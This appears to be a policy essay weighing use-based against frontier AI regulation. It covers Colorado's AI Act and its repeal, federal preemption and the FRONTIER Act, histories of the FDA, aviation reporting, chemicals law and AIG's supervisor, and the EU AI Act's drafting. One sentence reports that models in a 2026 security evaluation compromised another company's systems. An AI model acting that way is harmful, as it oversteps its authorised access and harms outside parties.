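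The risk of regulatory capture is not a good reason to prefer frontier rules to use-based ones because, if anything, capture should be easier under frontier rules. A law on AI in hiring affects thousands of employers, most of which care only slightly about it, while a frontier law affects a handful of rich companies. Each of those companies has a strong interest in what the regulator does and has employees the regulator would like to hire.

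### Misdirected work and false assurance

Rules can also cause harm by sending safety work in the wrong direction. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 LessWrong post, offers several very short stories about how this and other failures could happen. In one, regulators demand the wrong precautions, and safety staff spend their time on those instead of on work they consider more useful. The post predicts that more than one of the stories will come true if governments regulate AI heavily, though it does not predict all of them, and some contradict each other by design. These scenarios are not evidence, but they illustrate a problem that is easily left out of the transfer argument, which is that the specialists who fill out useless forms are often the ones who could have tested the model.

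A passed audit may do further damage if officials take it as proof of general safety. A hiring tool can treat men and women equally and still run on a model that helps users write malicious code. A bias auditor would be right to pass the tool, but a legislator who hears that the company "passed its AI audit" may see less need for a law on frontier models.

Companies might also stretch old approvals to cover new products. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will present a more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to avoid the cost of a new certification. The post compares this to the 737 MAX 8, which Boeing presented as a version of an older aircraft.

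Whether this would work depends on how a law defines change. Under Colorado's ADMT Act, a company that modifies a system becomes a developer only if the modification materially changes the system's intended or documented use. A model that becomes much better at hacking but still ranks job applicants has not changed in this sense, though the developer would have to tell customers about updates that may affect performance. The FRONTIER Act would cover changes to the model itself. It would count the computing power used in later modifications and require a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, with the Under Secretary setting the criteria for what counts as substantial. If frontier legislators copied the use-based definition, they would leave the gap that the post describes, but they could avoid it by covering changes to the model, as the bill does.

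### Political support and Colorado's AI Act

Early laws could also use up the political support that later laws need. Legislators may tire of the issue and ask why they need more rules when they already have some. But modest rules could instead make stronger ones easier to pass, because legislators get used to regulating AI and the rules expose dangerous behavior.

Some weak laws have been followed by strong ones and others have not. Even when a strong law follows a weak one, growing public concern may have caused both. On a smaller scale, psychologists have studied whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) reviewed the experiments and found mixed results, including some in which people became less likely to agree. The evidence gives little reason for confidence either way, and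 legislatures are not much like the individuals in these experiments.

Competition for resources is a simpler mechanism. An advocate who spends a month on a hiring bill can't spend that month on a frontier bill, but endorsing both takes almost no effort. Two bills compete seriously only if they need the same people, votes or time on the legislative calendar.

Colorado is the most useful case because its AI Act took two years of political effort and never took effect. The Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and was the first comprehensive state AI law. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, housing and health care. Businesses that used high-risk systems would have had to run a risk management program and assess the systems' impact every year. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed it, and attempts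 to amend it failed in the 2025 legislative session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported stronger protections.

The Act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes an April 27 court order, agreed to by the parties, that bars Colorado's attorney general from opening investigations or cases under the Act over anything companies do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the 2026 session.

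Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, after both houses passed it by overwhelming majorities. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to industry pressure, xAI's lawsuit, and criticism that the original law was too complex. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects it to wider concern about overregulation, which also led to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the delay to the EU AI Act.

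The new Act removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. Instead, companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before starting a case.

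Colorado therefore kept the use-based trigger but gave up many of the duties that might have built reusable capacity, which is close to the worst combination for frontier oversight. Impact assessments and reports of discrimination would have given the attorney general's staff regular practice in judging how companies manage risk, while notices to job applicants give them much less.

Colorado's choice to keep the use-based approach is still not clear evidence of lock-in. Legislators may have kept it because they wanted to protect people from unfair decisions, not because it was hard to replace. The repeal also shows that a use-based law can be fairly easy to change, at least before it takes effect. Colorado repealed the old Act even though companies that had prepared for it would lose some of their investment.

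The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), but it remains in doubt. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that the draft rules drew hundreds of comments, many about when technology "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The department adopted final rules in November. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI then had 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court decides. Writing the rules has given the department some practice, but it has not yet brought a case.

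Colorado is not among the three states with frontier laws. Its long dispute over SB 24-205 may be part of the reason, but most states have no frontier law, including many that never attempted anything as ambitious. Colorado's retreat also did not end interest in AI regulation elsewhere. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a trade group's request for a veto. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in November said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills, but the result does not suggest that the public is tired of AI regulation.

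### Federal preemption

Opposition to present-harm rules could still damage frontier rules through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The first preemption proposals barely distinguished between the two kinds of rule. One was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

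Under measures this broad, a backlash against a hiring law can remove a frontier law as well. Such a backlash can also outlast the law it targets. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that specifically mentions Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had already repealed that law. EPIC disputes the proposal's legal basis and says the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

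But frontier rules also provoke opposition on their own, apart from hiring rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia that would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate. This makes it hard to blame the whole federal campaign on present-harm rules.

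A draft bill in Congress has since treated the two kinds of law separately. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated the draft, called the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers objected, partly because they expected technology companies to use the ban in court against other state measures.

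The two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It limits state laws that impose frontier duties but leaves use-based rules alone. If the bill passed in that form, states could no longer add frontier duties to their use-based laws, which Mahoney and Thelen call layering, or repurpose those laws to impose such duties, which they call conversion. Congress would then be locking states into use-based rules, whatever the merits of a single national standard.

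The bill does leave one way for states to apply their experience with present AI harms to catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports from frontier developers and help enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. An attorney general's office that has handled AI consumer cases could use its investigators and trial lawyers against a frontier developer, but only under federal law.

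In November Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, an approach Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption." California or Illinois could keep stricter rules, and other states could add their own. As of early December 2026, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Congress has passed neither version, so state laws of both kinds remain in force unless a court or a state legislature removes them.

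### The case for regulating uses

Defenders of use-based regulation reply that the harm an AI system does depends on the context in which it is used. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing. A model that helps to write a persuasive email cannot reliably tell whether the sender is a criminal or a marketing department. The malicious part may be a link the sender adds later. An email provider that can see the link and the sender's history is better placed to stop the attack than the model's developer.

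Their second argument is that model thresholds quickly become outdated. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Developers can make smaller models more capable by improving data and training methods or by letting the models reason longer before answering. A law on hiring decisions avoids this problem because a rejected applicant has the same grievance whether the software took 10<sup>20</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

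The argument from context is convincing where a harmful plan has several steps and someone other than the developer can interrupt one of them. It is much weaker when the danger arises before a model has any customers. A thief can steal the weights during development, and in the OpenAI security evaluation of summer 2026, models compromised another company's systems. Rules on deployment would not apply in either case. The argument about aging thresholds is strong, but it supports updating the thresholds or adding other triggers at least as well as it supports abandoning frontier rules.

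Use-based laws can also drift. Colorado's ADMT Act excludes language systems that only provide information. If an employer asked a chatbot for "information" about candidates and then followed its opinion, officials would have to decide whether the exclusion still applied.

### Regulating companies instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would place duties on the few large companies that develop the most powerful models. The duties could apply once a company's annual spending on AI research and development reaches a set amount, possibly $1 billion. They argue that many of the gravest risks come from how a company operates as a whole, including how well it protects its models' weights and how it uses models internally. A company-wide duty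 can cover these activities without tying each one to a particular model or use.

This would avoid much of the lock-in problem. An agency with authority over the company could shift its attention from chatbots to autonomous agents without asking the legislature to create a new category. This approach would also spare the many small businesses that only use AI.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, combines this approach with a model threshold. Companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

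| Tier | Trigger | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
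| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to unredacted records |

A company that has spent $4 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million in total would be a large frontier developer under this bill, but it would fall short of the $500 million in annual revenue required for SB 53's higher tier. Spending is a better guide here because a young company can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published a statement in which a supporter praised the spending test for a different reason, saying it frees smaller companies from unnecessary federal red tape.

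The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* casts more doubt on company-level triggers, arguing that general measures of company size fit AI poorly because a small organization can produce a leading model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger partly meets this objection because it measures AI spending instead of the number of employees, but it would still miss a company that found a much cheaper way to build a frontier model.

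The FRONTIER Act would make that gap difficult to close, which shows that a law can be subject to lock-in even when it isn't based on uses. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. The regulator could exempt companies that no longer posed an unusual danger if costs rose, but Congress would have to act if costs fell and smaller companies could build catastrophic models.

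### A sum for weighing transfer against lock-in

A simple sum shows how the two effects could offset each other. Let *T* be the number of months a government would need to build frontier oversight from nothing. Let *s* be the share of that work that its present-harm bodies have already done, and *r* the number of months it loses because of unsuitable rules. Then:

net gain in months = *sT* − *r*

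The following numbers are illustrative. If *T* = 48 and *s* = 0.25, present-harm bodies save the government 12 months. It still gains time if unsuitable rules delay it by less than 12 months, but an 18-month delay would leave it 6 months behind. With *s* = 0.1, the saving would be only 4.8 months, and a short legislative dispute could cancel it.

Both *s* and *r* should include only the effects of present-harm rules, so *r* should exclude opposition that frontier laws would have met anyway, such as the White House letter on Utah's HB 286.

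The formula also assumes that each month of work saved brings frontier oversight a month closer, which may overstate the benefit of transfer. Suppose a government needs 12 months to write legal powers and 48 months to build secure testing facilities, and does both at once. If an older agency supplies the powers ready-made, the government saves 12 months of work but still waits 48 months before it can test a model safely.

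Nobody has measured *s* or *r*, but several kinds of evidence bear on them. Staffing at frontier offices and enforcement records are mainly evidence about *s*, because they can show which people, powers and precedents officials reused. The history of other regulators is evidence about both, since some agencies adapted to new dangers and others did not. The drafting of the EU AI Act is mainly evidence about *r*, because legislators had to fit general-purpose models into a law they had designed around uses. Studies of audits and incident reports bear on *s* if those systems find real problems, and on *r* if they give false assurance or collect the wrong information. The official response to the agent incidents of 2026 is the closest to a direct test, because governments had to act with the capacity they already had.

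## What the history of other regulators shows

Regulators in other fields have also had to move from familiar harms to larger ones. Historical cases can show that such a move is possible and how long it took, but not how often regulators manage it. Historians tend to pick agencies that became powerful or failed spectacularly, and they write few books about agencies that did routine work, such as checking labels, for decades without gaining further powers.

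The even split between two successes and two failures can't be used to estimate the odds of success, because the cases were hand-picked. Carpenter and Ezell write in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that light early rules could plausibly teach regulators lessons for stricter ones, but they know of no systematic evidence that regulation develops in one direction.

### Drug regulation in the United States

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials act against adulterated or mislabeled drugs that were already on sale. Its chief advocate, the government chemist Harvey Wiley, expected the law to work mainly through science. According to *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Junod, 2018), he expected chemists to detect violations by testing products, officials to explain the problem to the company, and the company to start selling pure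 goods. In the 1920s Wiley's old bureau, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began working with the US Pharmacopeia on reference standards for drugs such as digitalis, according to the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology.

According to an FDA chronology, the agency considered the 1906 act obsolete by 1933 and recommended a complete revision, which began a five-year fight in Congress. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* lists what officials wanted, including a clearer right to inspect factories, a ban on false therapeutic claims and control of advertising.

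In 1937, the Massengill company sold a medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol and killed 107 people by the FDA's count. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that the FDA commissioner assigned most of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists to the case. They had the skills to trace the product, but the law was almost useless because Massengill's only offense was using the word "elixir," which the rules reserved for drugs containing ethanol. If the label had read "solution," the company would apparently have broken no law.

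The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 led Congress to grant this legal power, but the FDA already had staff, laboratories and its own proposals for a new law. The agency received more than 1,200 applications in the first year of safety review, which a new office would have struggled to handle.

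The next step came in 1962, when a reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft was failing in Congress. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used the power of safety review to keep thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in other countries. The magazine Asterisk, in a former FDA employee's review of Daniel Carpenter's history *Reputation and Power*, recounts how a Senate subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. The article appeared in July, and by October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

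The FDA then decided to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938. It enlisted the National Academy of Sciences, which organized 180 specialists into 30 panels. The panels had assessed more than 3,400 drugs by the time the program ended in the early 1980s, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

Historians disagree about what drove these changes. The familiar explanation, which *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the tragedy narrative, is that a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond. Carpenter gives more credit to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how the public understood each disaster. The press paid limited attention to the elixir at first, when most of the known victims were African American men. Public sympathy grew after a report coauthored by the Department of Agriculture, which then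 housed the FDA, highlighted the death of a young white girl. If Carpenter is right, there is a stronger case that regulating present harms prepares governments for catastrophic risks, because it took an experienced agency to turn a disaster into a law. If the tragedy narrative is right, a government without such an agency might have passed the same law.

The same events can also be read as evidence that an agency can gain the right powers and still lock in a poor test. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1938 and 1962 laws "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing. It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

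Even on Carpenter's account, the FDA meets only the first half of the test for transfer. Officials clearly reused people and procedures, but it is less clear that they needed decades of labeling work first, because Congress had already created something like a gatekeeper for vaccines in 1902, four years before the labeling law. Moving from mislabeled drugs to poisonous ones was also a small change, since both came from the same industry and chemists could study both. Moving from hiring software to cyberattacks would be a much larger change for an agency.

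An agency can also lose capacity after building it. Carpenter thought that the FDA's power had waned since the 1990s. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology, questioned that claim because the 1997 law he blamed mostly wrote existing practice into statute. More recently, according to Asterisk, the agency lost an estimated 15% of its employees to staff cuts, and many of its most experienced leaders also left.

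### Aviation and the reporting of near misses

The US government has investigated air accidents since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has conducted the investigations since 1967. For a long time, though, investigators had no national system for learning from mistakes that almost caused a crash.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, and everyone on board died. The NTSB's investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this airline quickly warned its own pilots, but the other airlines never heard about it.

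The NTSB recommended a national system for reporting unsafe conditions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started one in April 1975. NASA took over the reports under a 1976 agreement. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and pilots risk less by admitting a mistake to NASA because it has no power to punish them. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year. The FAA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says the total had passed 558,000 by about 2002.

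This is good evidence that an established regulator can build something new quickly. After accident investigators found the gap, the FAA took only four months to start filling it and needed no new statute. But NASA acknowledges that winning the aviation community's trust took many years. The idea was also older than the crash, which made an existing proposal urgent. British regulators had defect reporting from 1964 and proposed mandatory incident reports in 1972, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*.

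It is harder to say how much the system improved safety. NASA is certain that it has saved lives, but NASA runs the system, and the number of reports doesn't measure how many crashes they prevented. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to take part, since they die in the same crashes as their passengers, and incident reporting for AI has to work without that incentive.

### Chemicals that were already on the market

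The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered industrial and commercial chemicals from manufacture to disposal and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate those that posed "unreasonable risks," according to *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021). However, tens of thousands of chemicals already in use could stay on the market without a review.

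The main problem was the legal test EPA had to meet before it could demand data from a chemical's manufacturer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on this problem for years. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that EPA first had to show that the chemical posed certain risks. This was often difficult without the manufacturer's data.

Restricting a chemical was harder still. EPA spent several years on a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1991 because it lacked "substantial evidence." GAO found in 1994 that EPA had restricted five existing chemicals since the law passed, and it found the same total in 2009. By then, the European Union and several other countries had largely banned asbestos, so the evidence had been enough for regulators working under other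 laws.

In 2016, forty years after passing the act, Congress amended it to require EPA to review existing chemicals systematically and decide whether certain new ones are safe before anyone manufactures them. In 2023 GAO reported that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals and had typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews of new ones on time. EPA also struggled to recruit and train staff. Four decades of reviewing few chemicals had evidently not prepared the agency to review many, which fits the transfer argument's claim that regulators build capacity by regulating.

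How much of the delay was due to lock-in is debatable. GAO wrote that EPA believed the law required extensive cost-benefit analysis, so part of the burden may have come from the agency's own reading of the law. Congress may also have had little interest in the subject, which would explain forty years of inaction even if the law was not hard to change. The original act also based EPA's authority on the chemicals themselves rather than their uses. Its flaw lay in who had to prove what, and a law on frontier models could have the same flaw.

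### The savings regulator that supervised AIG

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings institutions, known as thrifts, and the companies that owned them. Congress first regulated those parent companies in 1959 and expanded the rules in 1967. Michael E. Finn, a regional director of the office, testified that the purpose throughout was to protect the thrift and its depositors (*Statement of Michael E. Finn*, 2010).

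American International Group (AIG) was an insurance conglomerate with about $1 trillion in assets. When it opened a federal savings bank in 2000, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) became the supervisor of the whole group. The bank had $1.1 billion in assets in 2010, about 0.1% of what AIG had owned before the crisis. The danger was in another subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that require the seller to pay if a borrower or a bundle of loans defaults. The subsidiary stopped selling new swaps on mortgage debt in December 2005, when it already had $80 billion in obligations.

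OTS noticed part of the problem. It began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses in 2004, and in March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in the subsidiary's stress testing and risk management. Early in 2007 it recommended that the company revisit the assumptions in its financial models. Its most forceful step, in June 2007, concerned home loans, the area it knew best. It took formal enforcement action against the savings bank and required AIG to reserve $128 million to help borrowers.

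The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did not lower AIG's rating until March 2008. In August, OTS officials told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's liquidity, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The New York Fed disagreed, and on September 16 it lent AIG $85 billion to prevent a collapse.

Officials disagreed about the cause. Finn argued that nobody regulated credit default swaps and that Congress had never given OTS authority over risks to the whole economy. The crisis commission blamed AIG's poor risk management and the deregulation of derivatives, which kept state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps. It also criticized AIG's choice of a weak regulator, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight* reports that the acting director of OTS told senators his office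 had "some responsibility" and had not fully assessed how exposed AIG's instruments were.

The acting director's admission is hard to reconcile with a purely legal defense. By Finn's own account, OTS could examine the holding company and its subsidiaries. It could therefore look at the dangerous business, but its mandate and experience gave it little reason to treat that business as the main concern. OTS's supervision of AIG may also have reassured others. In January 2007 OTS learned that this supervision counted as equivalent to European supervision under EU rules for financial conglomerates, though the recognition gave OTS no new powers.

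Specialist regulators did not save AIG either. A second large drain on its cash came from a program that lent out securities and put much of the cash it received into mortgage-backed investments. State insurance regulators had approved the agreements behind it. This weakens the case as evidence for lock-in, since some of the losses arose in businesses that had the right kind of supervisor.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created a council to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole.

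### Time scales and the pace of AI

The table shows how many years passed between the first federal law in each field and the measure that filled its most serious gap. Adopting that measure did not always solve the problem, as EPA's missed deadlines show.

| Field | First law | Later measure | Years between | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety | 1906 | Review before sale, 1938 | 32 | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide |
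| Drug efficacy | 1906 | Proof that drugs work, 1962 | 56 | Thalidomide births abroad and a timely leak |
| Air safety | 1926 | Confidential incident reports, 1976 | 50 | Crash of TWA Flight 514 |
| Industrial chemicals | 1976 | Systematic review of existing chemicals, 2016 | 40 | Long-standing complaints about EPA's powers |
| Owners of savings institutions | 1959 | Oversight of risks to the financial system, 2010 | 51 | The 2008 financial crisis |

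Every gap lasted more than thirty years, including those in the two cases that favor transfer. The time governments took to act once officials had identified the problem varied more. The FDA waited five years for its new law, the FAA acted four months after the crash, and Congress amended the chemicals law 22 years after GAO's 1994 report.

AI is changing on a much shorter timescale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. By METR's estimates, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could handle tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026). Task length therefore grew more than 270-fold in three years, doubling every four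 and a half months on average. At that rate, it would double about once in the time the FAA took to respond, and about thirteen times during a five-year legislative fight.

The measure is rough. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to how long it can work. The trend also may not last for thirteen more doublings. But even if it were much slower, a bill drafted at the start of such a fight would describe models that few people still used by the end.

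AI regulation may also take less time than the history of other regulators suggests. The FDA developed slowly partly because drug regulation depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Later regulators can copy earlier ones, as other countries copied the FDA. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in 2024, but another, SB 53, was in force by January 2026. Legislatures can evidently pass a frontier AI law within a few years, although building an office that can test models competently may take longer.

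### What separates the cases

Authority over the source of the danger made a large difference. The FDA regulated drugs themselves, so Congress could address unsafe and ineffective drugs by expanding the agency's powers. OTS supervised AIG because AIG owned a small savings bank. A city department that regulates employers' use of hiring software would be in a similar position if asked to supervise the company behind the underlying model. Broad authority is not enough, though. In its first 33 years with authority over nearly every industrial chemical, EPA restricted only five existing ones.

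EPA's greater handicap was having to prove a risk before it could demand data. After 1938, a drug company had to submit its evidence to the FDA before it could sell a drug. Carpenter (2007), in a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*, argues that this veto over market entry gives the FDA far more influence than its budget would suggest. That influence fades once a drug is on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26, according to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

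Current AI laws improve on the 1976 chemicals law by requiring evidence from companies without making the regulator prove a danger first. Local Law 144 requires an audit, and SB 53 requires safety reports. But neither law makes a company wait for a regulator's approval, which is the FDA's strongest means of getting good evidence.

Access to data also helps only if officials test for the right risks. Until June 2007, AIG's own models showed almost no risk of loss on its swaps, even in their worst-case scenarios. Carpenter and Ezell note that financial stress tests existed before 2008 but did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI models could fail in the same way, since testers look for dangers they have already imagined.

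Drug and chemical regulation differ most clearly in their willingness to revisit old decisions. The FDA reviewed 24 years of past drug approvals, while Congress did not give the EPA a similar duty for chemicals until 2016. An AI agency would need to be able to re-examine models that companies released before the law existed or before anyone knew how to test them. Even that may come too late if someone steals a model's weights before release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that unreleased drugs carry little risk of this kind.

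The drug and aviation regulators could also learn from disasters because those disasters were limited. Carpenter and Ezell warn that gradual learning may fail with AI if the most severe harms create a situation that is hard to escape. Current law sets a low threshold for such harms, at 50 people in Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about twice that many, so the disaster that led Congress to require drug safety testing was on the scale that frontier AI laws are supposed to prevent.

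## How the EU AI Act moved from uses to general-purpose models

The EU AI Act offers closer evidence on lock-in than the history of drugs or chemicals. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament were still amending it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The drafts therefore show how far lawmakers could extend a use-based framework and when they decided to add separate rules for general-purpose models.

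The AI Act was easier to change as a draft than it would have been in force, because no company had yet paid to comply with it and no agency had organized itself around it. If lock-in affected the drafts, it came from habits of thought, the Act's legal form and the interests of the companies and governments involved.

### The product-safety design of 2021

Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the law's purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market." The Commission modeled its proposal on EU product safety law, under which manufacturers must make sure a product meets certain requirements before selling it.

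Those requirements often depend on what the product is for. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric will go under a road and another if it will go into a dam. Purpose matters in consumer law too. A French court canceled the sale of a pony that was two centimeters taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit.

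The AI Act wrote this idea into its definition of a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider intends, according to the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the system. In the 2021 proposal, the intended purpose largely determined whether a system was high-risk and what the provider had to do. The list of high-risk uses included screening job applications, scoring credit and assessing students. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024).

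Providers also had to test a system only as far as its intended purpose required. For software that sorts résumés, a test for bias against protected groups might have been enough. This spared companies unnecessary work, but nobody would have had to check whether the model inside the software could also write malicious code.

The Act also took the term "placing on the market" from product law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it means the first supply of a product in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. This is a sensible moment to start regulating toasters, but it is less suitable for an AI model, which can be dangerous before it has any customers.

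Boine and Rolnick trace the Act's design to the harms people were discussing when the Commission prepared it. In 2018 the Commission had described AI as systems that analyze their environment and take actions "with some degree of autonomy." By 2021 it described AI as software that generates outputs for objectives set by humans. In between, public debate had turned to statistical tools such as COMPAS, which helped American officials predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The program calculated its scores from five or six variables, so it was neither autonomous nor general-purpose. Bias in predicting reoffending was one of the few concrete harms in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which first set out its approach.

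OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model not designed for any particular use, four months after the White Paper and ten months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick attribute the Commission's decision to keep its approach to path dependence. They are probably right that attention to present harms shaped the categories. But the Commission might not have written rules for general-purpose models in 2021 even if nobody had heard of COMPAS, since few governments were considering such rules then.

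### Why a general-purpose model escaped the list

Suppose a company offers a language model and describes it only as a tool for producing text. The high-risk list consists of purposes, and the company has stated none of them, so the model is not high-risk and the company has none of the duties that go with that label. This would still be true if the model were ten times more capable, because the list does not include capability.

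Even if the company wanted to comply, it would not know how. Providers of high-risk systems had to use data suited to the people on whom customers would use the system, and reach a level of accuracy appropriate to its purpose. A hospital in Finland and a bank in Portugal would need different data and different tests. A geotextile manufacturer can meet two standards, but a model has too many possible uses for the company to prepare for each one, and the company trains the model before customers choose how to use it.

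The duties would then fall on customers, many of which would be schools, courts and emergency services. A school that used the model to grade exams would have to document how the model worked and show that its training data represented the students, although only the developer had that information. Boine and Rolnick expected such customers to break the law, avoid the model or try to comply without the means to do so.

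The gap was worse for catastrophic risk. For exam grading, the law at least made someone responsible, even if it was the wrong party. The high-risk list also covered AI used as a safety component in running an electricity supply, but not a model that could help someone attack one, and an attacker would be unlikely to register the model as a high-risk system.

### How the Council tried to stretch the design

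The Council was the first to address the problem. Its presidency passes to a different member state every six months, and three presidencies each tried a different approach.

In November 2021, Slovenia proposed stating explicitly in the Act that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, so supplying one would trigger no duties. Anyone who put such a system to a high-risk use would become its provider.

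France reversed that position in May 2022. Under its proposal, providers of general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation. However, a provider could avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The list of high-risk uses was short and specific, so a sentence in the terms of use would have been enough.

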